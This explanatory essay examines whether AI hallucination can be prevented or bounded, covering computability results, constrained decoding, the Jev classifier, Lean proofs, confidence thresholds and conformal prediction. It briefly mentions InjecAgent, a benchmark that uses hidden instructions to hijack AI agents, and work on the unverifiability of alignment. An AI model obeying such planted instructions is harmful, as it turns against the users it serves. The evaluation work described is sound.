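The procedure in the proof is a "rote memorizer", which stores the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, almost every question a user asks is already stored. But an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the proof would require more examples than that to cover questions of this length. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no procedure can succeed with far less data without further assumptions about language.

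They intend this as a rebuttal, not a practical method, and the rebuttal succeeds. If a chatbot often hallucinates, the diagonal theorem does not explain why, and the cause must be its data or its algorithm. The result is also consistent with the statistical bound on facts seen once, because with this much data hardly any question would be new.

It gives a vendor little assurance, however. No real product has data on this scale, and the second assumption fails as soon as customers ask different kinds of questions. It also fails if someone searches for questions the system gets wrong, since those questions are not random draws.

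### When the future differs from the training data

Bowen Xu rejects this second assumption for any system meant to have general intelligence. Such a system has to work in what he calls an open world, where its tasks are not fixed in advance and the future may not resemble the past. He separates three sources of error:

- **Change in the world.** A system says that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. He does not count this as hallucination.
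- **False memorization.** The system contradicts something in its training data. Developers can in principle correct this, because the data are finite.
- **False generalization.** The system extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails. He considers this inevitable.

He illustrates false generalization with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which gets its food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it. He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is better than another unless we assume something about the cases it will face. A second model that checks the first would not solve the problem, because it would also face new cases.

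This argument shows that past data cannot guarantee correct future answers, but it does not show that errors must occur. The turkey, for example, predicted correctly every morning but one. Bowen Xu's reason for rejecting abstention is also about usefulness. If a system knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, we want it to work out 1 × 2 instead of saying "I don't know". He accepts that errors can become negligible in a sufficiently restricted domain, so his argument is strongest against a vendor who offers a guarantee for a general assistant based on its training data.

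### What a system that abstains can still answer

The diagonal argument no longer produces a contradiction if the system may abstain, but this leaves open how much the system can still answer. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) defines hallucination as a wrong yes or no, so an abstention is not an error. A system can therefore avoid all errors by always abstaining, but in some domains no program can both avoid errors and answer every question in a required set.

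His example is a consistent formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. The required set contains every sentence that the theory proves or refutes. The system must answer yes to the provable sentences and no to the refutable ones, and may abstain on those the theory leaves undecided.

To see why this is impossible, suppose that a program *F* does it and always finishes. A standard technique lets us write a sentence *G* of arithmetic that is equivalent to "*F* does not answer yes to *G*".

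- If *F* answers yes, the theory can prove this by following *F*'s computation step by step. The theory therefore refutes *G*, and *F* should have answered no.
- If *F* answers no or abstains, the theory can prove that too. The theory therefore proves *G*, and *F* should have answered yes.

*F* can avoid an error only by abstaining on *G*, even though *G* has a proof. *F*'s owners could store the answer to *G* in a table, but the new program would have the same problem with a different statement.

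A program that is allowed to run forever can eventually answer every question in the required set correctly by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. It never stops on undecided sentences. A product needs a time limit, which turns these endless searches into abstentions but also cuts off some searches that would have succeeded. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even allowing the program to run forever is not enough.

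He presents all this as a direct consequence of classical theorems. It concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real system would have to abstain.

The obstacle disappears in a decidable domain, where some algorithm correctly answers every question. Presburger arithmetic is the standard example. Its sentences are about whole numbers and may use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either *y* + *y* or *y* + *y* + 1 for some *y*". Around 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide whether any such sentence is true, so a program that runs it can answer every question about them correctly without abstaining.

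The algorithm can take impractically long to run. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli cite a proof that deciding sentences of length *n* can take at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. When *cn* reaches 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. A product with a time limit must therefore abstain on some sentences, even though the algorithm could eventually decide them. Imamura adds that the existence of an algorithm doesn't establish whether a deployed language model answers correctly. The guarantee applies only to a product that runs the algorithm.

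### What retrieval has to assume

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also limit their theorem for individual models to systems that learn about the truth only from examples. They say that it does not apply to a model that receives information from a database or another outside source. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, turn this exception into a theorem about retrieval. In the abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they call the escape "absolute".

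The outside source is modeled as an oracle, which answers any question, and the truth is defined as whatever the oracle returns. Another diagonal construction shows that a model working alone answers some question incorrectly. A model that copies the oracle's answer is always right by definition.

The proof therefore assumes the hard part, which is that the source has a correct answer to every question, the search finds it, and the model copies it faithfully. For the halting problem, the source would need correct answers about every program, and no program could produce such a source. Adding a real database doesn't take a system outside computability theory either. With a fixed set of documents, the model, the search software and the documents together form one ordinary program, and the diagonal construction can produce a ground truth that contradicts its answers.

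An experiment by Shi and colleagues illustrates the gap between an oracle and a document store. They gave the language model Mistral-7B a collection of invented scientific facts, such as that "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor, and asked it 1,000 questions. With retrieval, it answered about 98.6% correctly. In a test with 15% noise in the data, it scored 76.5%. Retrieval can still be very useful, but its accuracy has to be measured, and this theorem cannot guarantee it.

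### Certifying that a program lacks an ability

A vendor who says that a system cannot do something is making a claim about its behaviour. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits how anyone could check such claims. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. The Open Logic Project's *rice theorem* formally treats properties as sets of computable functions and shows that the only decidable ones are the empty set and the set of all computable functions.

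The reason is again the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever open a safe. For any program *P*, we could give the checker a program that runs *P* in isolation and then opens the safe. That program opens the safe if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that nobody can currently prove safe or unsafe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. In Pérez-Acle's tests of between 10 and a million steps, the program never opened the safe.

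He also shows that prohibitions are hard to check in only one direction. Running an unsafe program for long enough will show it opening the safe, but no amount of watching can prove that a safe program will never do so. A time limit makes the question decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program for the whole permitted time.

A language model with a maximum input and output length has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem does not strictly prevent a complete check, but there are too many inputs to check them all in practice.

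Several papers apply these results to AI safety. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that no program can verify whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given judge for every input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. Both results concern methods that must work for every system, but a vendor needs to verify only one.

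Engineers can often verify a particular program, and Wikipedia's article *Rice's theorem* lists several ways to do it. They can attach a proof of correctness to the code, or use abstract interpretation, which catches many bugs without settling every case. If the program has finitely many states, they can use model checking, which examines the states it can reach.

Rice's theorem also leaves structural properties (those of the code itself) decidable, and these sometimes guarantee behaviour. For example, a gatekeeper can refuse every program that contains the command to open the safe. If programs cannot create that command while running, the gatekeeper never admits an unsafe one. It also refuses some safe programs, including the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle's own proposal is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must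 refuse.

The gatekeeper's rule works because only one identifiable command opens the safe. No single command in a language model's code gives it the ability to write malware or plan an attack. Those abilities depend on the weights, so a vendor cannot show that the model lacks them by inspecting the code for a forbidden command.

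## Fixed answer lists, enforced formats and machine-checked proofs

A vendor cannot confirm from a model's weights that the model lacks an ability, but it can use software to block every output outside a permitted set before it reaches the user. If the software works, this guarantee holds for every input. Its usefulness depends on whether the permitted set excludes the errors that matter to the user.

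### Blocking tokens that break the format

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given format or list. The developer first writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted strings. The software then works as follows:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software determines which tokens could continue the text into a permitted string, and sets the probability of all others to zero.
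3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, draws a token and appends it to the text.
4. It repeats these steps until the text is complete under the grammar.

Suppose a form has a field called "approved" that must contain "true" or "false". The model gives "probably" a probability of 60%, "true" 20%, "false" 10% and all other tokens 10%. After step 2, only "true" and "false" remain, and rescaling gives them two thirds and one third. The form will therefore contain a definite answer, even though "probably" was the model's most likely output.

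The guarantee is that every finished output has the right format. It does not cover output that the software cuts off at a length limit. It also barely restricts any field where the grammar permits free text, because the model can write anything there.

### A list of real court cases

The same method can restrict answers to a fixed list. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If a legal research tool can only cite cases from a list of real decisions, it cannot cite an invented one.

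A model restricted to a list of real cases can still cite an irrelevant one, and blocking tokens that don't match the list can make this more likely. Suppose a lawyer asks for a precedent on injuries to airline passengers. The list includes *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a 1999 US Supreme Court decision on such injuries, and *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision on the courts' power to strike down laws. Without the list, the model would probably produce an invented case beginning with "Martinez". It gives the token "Mar" a probability of 70% and "El" 20%, and the list blocks every other first token. The model will therefore probably choose "Mar", which the list then forces it to complete as *Marbury*.

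After rescaling, "Mar" has a probability of 78%. If the software draws it, the only permitted continuation is "bury v. Madison", even though the model gave "bury" a probability of 1% after "Mar". The tool therefore cites *Marbury* 78% of the time. Suppose the software instead scored each complete citation before rescaling, and the model was certain to finish "El" with the rest of the *El Al* title. Before rescaling, *Marbury* would then have a probability of 0.7% and *El Al* 20%, so the tool would cite *Marbury* about 3% of the time.

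Even with better scoring, the tool could cite a decision that a later court has overruled. If it also writes a sentence describing the decision, that sentence is free text and may be false.

Some chatbots apply the same idea to whole answers. Ami's *Mixed Model* describes a product that uses generative AI to help understand the customer and a second system to ensure that it outputs only wording the client has approved. Ami calls the product "incapable of hallucinations". The approved list does prevent invented wording, but the product can still choose the wrong answer, as can the lookup table with a language model in front of it. For example, if a customer asks whether a policy covers theft abroad, the product might send the approved paragraph about theft at home.

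### Jev, a model that returns no text

The best-known product of this kind is Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on methods behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) writes that Jev gives up text generation and "*can't*" hallucinate.

A developer sends Jev some information, such as a customer's message, and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. The last column below gives invented examples of errors that remain possible.

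| Type | What Jev returns | A possible error in valid format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | One option from a list, a probability for each option and a confidence value | It sends a billing complaint to the sales team. |
| Score | A score on a rubric, probabilities and a confidence value | It gives an emergency the lowest score for urgency. |
| Noul | A number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true | It returns 0.98 for "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature". |

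Almeida's guarantee against type errors, meaning outputs of the wrong form, is plausible and easy to test, since, as he points out, a single counterexample would refute it. @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速* (2026) reports that TypeSafe also claims a 0% hallucination rate for tool calls, which are instructions to other software. If the developer lists the tools in advance, Jev can't call one that doesn't exist, but it can still choose "delete" when the user wanted "archive".

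According to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, the company bases the broader claim on the fact that users supply the context and define the outputs in advance. But the model can still choose the wrong output from those defined. Exame (2026) unintentionally illustrates this with a customer who reports a double charge on a card. The magazine's imagined output gives technical support 0.85, billing 0.08 and sales 0.07. The format is valid, but most companies would want that message to go to billing.

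Critics disagree about whether such a mistake counts as a hallucination. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can't hallucinate* accepts that Jev cannot hallucinate, because hallucination requires sentences or factual claims. The article attributes this to a design that picks from at most 255 options, which it does not consider a breakthrough. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, similarly calls the claim close to a guarantee by definition. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Jev*, writes that the design rules out type errors, not hallucinations.

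If hallucination means presenting a false statement as fact, Cornelißen is right. A developer can put any statement into a Noul question, and a number close to 1 marks it as true. TypeSafe's claim is defensible only if "hallucination" means invented text. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* says that Jev does not hallucinate in the familiar chatbot sense but can misclassify information, fall to adversarial attacks or respond to the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning.

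TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* adds that Jev is less accurate when questions take several steps or the input contains irrelevant material. By 20 September, TypeSafe had not published a model card (a standard description of a model and its tests), the model's weights or any benchmark scores.

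Jev was still adopted quickly. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) reports that the announcement drew almost 40 million views and that some 2,000 GitHub projects used Jev within a week. TypeSafe had launched with a $40 million seed round led by the investment firm DCVC. It then raised $870 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation*, which also relays the company's claim that a third of Fortune 500 companies use Jev. Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI have created models with the same basic design, so buyers may soon hear similar claims from other vendors.

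Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, describes Jev as essentially a text classifier, but far more general than classifiers built for a single task. Software can also use its answers directly. The drawback is that Jev gives no written reasons. Neely considers this acceptable for sorting possible fraud cases, but much less so where the law requires an explanation. He admits that a chatbot's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but considers it the only audit trail available to outsiders.

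### Fifty errors in a thousand decisions

The probabilities are more useful to a buyer than the claim about hallucination, provided they are calibrated. Suppose Jev makes 1,000 decisions with perfectly calibrated 95% confidence. About 50 will be wrong, and all 50 will be in valid format. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64. The buyer can therefore estimate well how many decisions are wrong, but can't identify them from the calibrated probabilities.

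Errors can also add up when a program combines several answers. TypeSafe advises developers to split a complicated judgement into narrow questions, but if a program needs ten answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A program can sometimes combine answers so that one mistake doesn't decide the result. Tech Trenches reports that splitting up the question cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8% in an experiment on a filter for 130 computer commands. The experiment did not test whether an ordinary classifier would have done as well with the same questions.

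In practice, Jev's calibration varies from task to task. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, asked Jev to assign each message to one of 77 categories. Its mean stated confidence was 88.1%, but only 79.5% of its answers were right, which leaves about 253 wrong ones. The results varied with the stated confidence:

- Jev stated a confidence of 1.0 for 41% of the messages, and 97.5% of those answers were right. That means about 13 errors at full confidence.
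- When its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% of its answers were right.
- For 6.2% of all messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero. A program that fell back on Jev's second choice would therefore still get these wrong.

Islam, who works for a consultancy, also describes two tests by other people. In one, Jev predicted face 1 for all 400 rolls of a fair die. Its mean stated probability was 82.9%, but it was right 19% of the time. The other, by Rafe and Das, used police reports of Texas car crashes, and Jev was underconfident.

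*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) explains why no vendor can guarantee calibration for every customer. If two companies send Jev identical messages with the same question, it returns the same probability to both, but 70% of such messages may be spam at one company and 40% at the other. Jev cannot be calibrated for both unless the input distinguishes them. Molas therefore recommends using its outputs to rank cases, and adjusting the probabilities with a few hundred labelled examples from the customer's data. In Islam's test, an adjustment fitted to only 50 labelled messages reduced the typical calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059.

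The company's own evaluation does not settle the question either. According to @IT, TypeSafe compared Jev's answers with the average probabilities of two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so the score measures agreement with those models. If both make the same mistake, Jev scores better by repeating it.

High-confidence answers can still be very reliable on a particular task. Tech Trenches describes a test on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an AI agent. The test accepted only answers with a certainty of at least 0.90. These covered 41.1% of the cases, or about 454, and all were right. The same calculation as for *n* correct answers in a row gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The bound holds only if future cases come from the same source and the tester did not choose the threshold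 after seeing these results.

### Short answers do not limit ability

A fixed list of answers does not prevent superhuman performance. A chess engine chooses only from a list of legal moves, so it can't make an illegal move, yet it still beats every human. Each choice is simple, but a long series of choices can carry out a complicated plan.

@IT describes a TypeSafe demonstration in which a program plays the video game *DOOM* by asking Jev what to do ten times a second. If each question offered eight actions, there would be about 10⁵⁴² possible sequences in one minute of play. The list would guarantee that every action is one of the eight, but not that the developer foresaw the resulting sequence.

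### Checking a proof

Formal proof can guarantee something about the content of an answer as well as its format. Mathematicians and programmers can write theorems and proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Here is a small example:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here refers to a theorem already in Lean's library. A language model can write such proofs, and the system handles them as follows:

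1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean.
2. The model proposes a proof.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.
4. If it rejects the proof, the model can try again. The system releases the theorem only after the kernel accepts a proof.

The model can hallucinate freely in step 2 because the kernel rejects any proof with a false step. Users therefore have to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the model. They also have to check that the proof is complete, since Lean lets them mark unfinished parts with `sorry` and only gives a warning.

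A checker of this kind is consistent with the results from computability theory, which limit the search for proofs. Checking a finished proof is much easier, since the kernel only has to examine each step. If the model fails to find a proof, the system can report that it has no answer.

### The gap between the question and the theorem

An accepted proof guarantees the formal statement, but the user asked a question in ordinary language. Someone has to translate the question into a specification, a precise statement of the conditions the answer or program must meet. The kernel can't check whether that translation captures what the user meant.

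Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can make an account balance negative. A model might write this as:

`∀ balance withdrawal : Nat, balance - withdrawal ≥ 0`

Lean accepts a one-line proof of this. But `Nat` contains only zero and the positive whole numbers, and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is true of these numbers but does not show whether the bank's software allows overdrafts. To get a useful guarantee, the bank would have to use numbers that can be negative and state the rules its software follows.

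The start-up Harmonic makes one of the strongest commercial claims based on Lean. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, told TechCrunch in July 2025 that the company guarantees no hallucinations in the quantitative subjects that its system, Aristotle, supports. *Aristotle: IMO-level Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) reports that the system produced formally checked solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence of ability. The Lean check provides assurance about each theorem it accepts, but it does not guarantee that Aristotle will translate a user's question into Lean correctly.

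Even experts can misjudge what a formal proof has established. In November 2025, Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev announced that Aristotle had proved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he traced the problem to a 1996 paper. Aristotle's proof was valid, but the paper had posed a harder version. Both versions ask whether sums of certain powers can produce every sufficiently large whole number. The version Aristotle proved also allows the number 1 in the sums, which makes it much easier.

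Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to test chatbot answers against company rules. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and the service turns it into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question about leave, language models translate the question and answer into the same logical form. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on missing information.

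When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy". Even at 99%, the best case, about 10 in every 1,000 checks would be wrong. The solver's logic can be exact, but the language models can make mistakes in translating its input. Suppose the policy grants leave only to full-time staff, and an employee writes "I work here most days". If the model translates this as full-time employment, the solver may reach a wrong answer through valid logic. The checks also compare an answer only with the uploaded rules, so they would approve an answer that follows from an outdated policy.

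In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so readers have to rely on human review for those. Where there is a Lean proof, Lean checks it, but readers must still check that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

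### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from mathematics to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

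For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar. The specification might require the pump to keep the chance of dangerously low blood sugar below one in a million per day, and the verifier would have to prove that the pump's program meets this limit. If the model leaves out the effect of an illness, the patient may be unsafe even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the guarantee is relative to the world model, and that this model must account for uncertainty.

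Andrew Dickson (2024) considers this a severe limitation. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that our models and measurements of the physical world are too incomplete to give strong guarantees about the threats that matter most. His objection is weakest for a device with few inputs and well-understood physics, and much stronger for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to predict how they respond.

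"Everything the system says is true" is even harder to specify. A vendor could replace it with "every statement matches this database", which a program can check, but as with the lookup table, the entries may be false. Defining truth formally is a problem even for arithmetic, since Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly its true sentences. A stronger language can define them, but the same problem then arises for that language.

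"Not superhuman" has no adequate specification either. It would have to list every relevant task, the best human performance on each, and the time and tools the system may use. Nobody knows the best human performance on a task no one has tried, and records change as people improve. A vendor could instead specify a maximum score on one test, but a system could meet that limit and still outperform everyone at something else. Even with a perfect definition, Rice's theorem would rule out a checker that works for every program.

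Dalrymple and colleagues do not need that specification, because they aim to make powerful systems safe to use. A controller for an electricity grid could balance supply and demand better than any human operator and still come with a proof that, according to the world model, it will not overload any power line.

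## Letting the model decline to answer

A formal proof needs a specification, and most factual questions have none. A vendor can instead let the system decline when it is unsure. Declining every question would prevent errors but provide no answers, and Imamura's theorem shows that in some domains no program can both avoid errors and answer every question it should. In practice, the useful measure is how many correct answers a system withholds for each error it avoids.

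### A threshold on confidence

The usual method is a confidence threshold. The system gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and shows the answer only if the score is above the threshold. The score can come from token probabilities, from prompting the model for a confidence estimate, or from generating several answers and measuring how often they agree.

Suppose a system has 100 questions to answer and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It has 0.95 confidence in 40 of its answers, 0.7 in 30 and 0.3 in the other 30. On average, 38 answers in the first group, 21 in the second and 9 in the third will be right.

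| Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 59 | 11 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 9 wrong answers but withholds 21 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about a drug dose almost certainly does that much harm. In other work, a failed attempt does little harm. Jackson and colleagues give the example of writing new software features, where attempts that might not work are still useful.

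A developer who cannot quantify the harm can set a target error rate instead. They run the system on a few hundred questions with known answers, sort the results by confidence, and pick the lowest threshold that meets the target. They should then check the threshold on new questions, because one chosen for doing well on one sample will usually do slightly worse on the next.

A threshold does not limit what the system can do on the questions it answers. A program that declines to read half of all X-rays could still outperform every radiologist on the other half.

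### When the confidence is wrong

Now suppose the same system is overconfident, and only 32 of the 40 answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right. A threshold of 0.9 then lets through 8 wrong answers instead of 2. If answers with higher confidence are still right more often, the developer can partly fix this by using labelled examples to choose a threshold that accounts for the overconfidence.

No confidence threshold can remove errors made with the highest possible confidence, unless the system declines everything. In Islam's test, even the strictest threshold would have let through the 13 or so errors that Jev made at full confidence.

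Measuring agreement between answers has a similar weakness. It works well for a birthday the model never learned, because each guess is likely to be different. But if the training text repeats a false date many times, the model may give that date every time, and the answer will pass the check.

### A proven bound on false claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even when the confidence numbers are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest, which suits long answers that are mostly right. It works as follows:

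1. The developer collects questions like the ones users will ask, and the model answers them.
2. Software, usually another language model, splits each answer into separate claims.
3. The software gives each claim a confidence. One option is to count how often the claim comes up again when the model answers the same question several times.
4. People label each claim as true or false.
5. Each answer gets a score, which is the highest confidence of any false claim in it. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score.
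6. The developer uses these scores to set a threshold. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim whose confidence is not above the threshold, and joins the remaining claims back into text.

For example, suppose a short biography contains four claims. The claims about the person's birthplace (confidence 0.9) and degree (0.8) are true, but those about a prize (0.6) and the number of children (0.3) are false. The answer's score is 0.6, because deleting every claim at or below 0.6 would leave only true ones.

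Let α be the risk that the developer accepts, and *n* the number of labelled answers. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. The guarantee is then

P(all kept claims are correct) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.72, the system keeps only claims with a confidence above 0.72.

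To see why this works, consider the score of the next answer, which nobody knows because nobody has labelled its claims. The claims that the system keeps are all true exactly when this score is 0.72 or lower. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 90, and so scores no higher than 0.72, is 90 in 100. Ties can only raise the chance of such a score. The argument holds even if the confidence numbers are arbitrary, because it does not depend on what they mean.

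The same formula shows why this method cannot guarantee that a system will never hallucinate. With 99 examples, the lowest risk a developer can choose is 1%, which sets the threshold at the largest of the 99 scores. A risk of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. No number of examples is enough for a risk of zero, which would require the system to delete everything.

### How much text is left

The guarantee holds even when the confidence numbers are bad, but the system then has to delete more claims. Suppose every answer contains eight true claims and two false ones, and the confidence numbers are random and uniform between 0 and 1. With plenty of labelled examples, the threshold for α = 0.1 would be about 0.95. The system would keep about 5% of all claims, or about one claim for every two answers.

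If the confidence of false claims were spread between 0 and 0.5, and that of true claims still between 0 and 1, the threshold would be about 0.47. The system would keep about four of the eight true claims in each answer. Both versions have the same guarantee, but only the second would be of much use.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems. They report that it can guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. At those levels, up to one or two answers in ten may still contain a false claim.

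Another problem is that an answer with no claims left counts as correct, because it contains nothing false. Suppose 50 of every 100 answers are empty. The bound with α = 0.1 still allows 10 of the 100 to contain a false claim. Those 10 must be among the 50 that contain text, so one in five non-empty answers could contain a false claim.

### An average over similar questions

The 90% is also an average over all questions. Suppose a medical chatbot gets 800 questions about common drugs and 200 about rare ones. If its filtered answers are fully correct for 97% of the first group and 62% of the second, then 776 + 124 = 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct. The bound holds, but 38% of the answers about rare drugs contain a false claim.

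The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. A developer calibrates on just one set of 99 answers, which may be unusually easy or hard. For a single set, the true rate of correct answers will typically be between about 84% and 95%. More labelled examples narrow this range.

The statistical guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones, and the developer must calibrate again after replacing the language model. "Correct" means whatever the labellers took it to mean. If they checked claims against an encyclopedia, the guarantee covers only agreement with that encyclopedia.

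A later paper, *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), addresses the averaging problem with guarantees that take account of the topic. For a hard question, its method can also accept and state a higher risk to avoid deleting nearly the whole answer. Stating the risk for each question is more honest than giving a single average, though a user who sees "60%" next to an answer may not be very reassured.

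*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) addresses mathematical arguments, in which a step can be true but unsupported once the system has deleted the step before it. The method records which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. On mathematics problems, it reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

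A system can also make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it, as in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025). "She was born in 1961" might become "she was born in the early 1960s". The vaguer claim is more likely to be true and keeps some of the information.

All of these methods need labelled examples of the kind of question the customer will ask. A vendor who quotes a conformal guarantee should therefore be able to say where the examples came from, how many there were and how much text the system usually deletes.

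### Current rates on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience shows how today's models trade off errors against coverage. In it, Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, ask original questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date. They report giving the models no documents or search tools and telling them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

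Another language model then grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. It does the same if a model replies that it does not know and then mentions two names that might be right, so it does not penalize a sufficiently hedged guess.

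The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so multiplying it by the number of such questions per 100 gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the same number, because the net score is right answers minus wrong ones.

In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of the beginning of November 2026. Figures with "about" are calculations from the published scores.

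| Model | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Declined or partly right per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 69% | about 22 | about 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | 11% | about 5 | about 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48 | 4% | about 2 to 4 | about 50 or more |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon's net score was no higher than that of Fable 5.1, which came third with 46. At a 4% hallucination rate, a model that got more than about 48 questions in 100 right would have scored above 46, so Argon's accuracy was at most about 48%.

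Carbon had the best net score, at 54. It gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

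On the original test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and answered 16% of the questions correctly, which works out to 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% and an accuracy of 67.2% for Fable 5.1 on the same test, or about 24 wrong answers per 100. The newer model's rate was almost three times as high, but it gave only slightly more wrong answers and four times as many correct ones.

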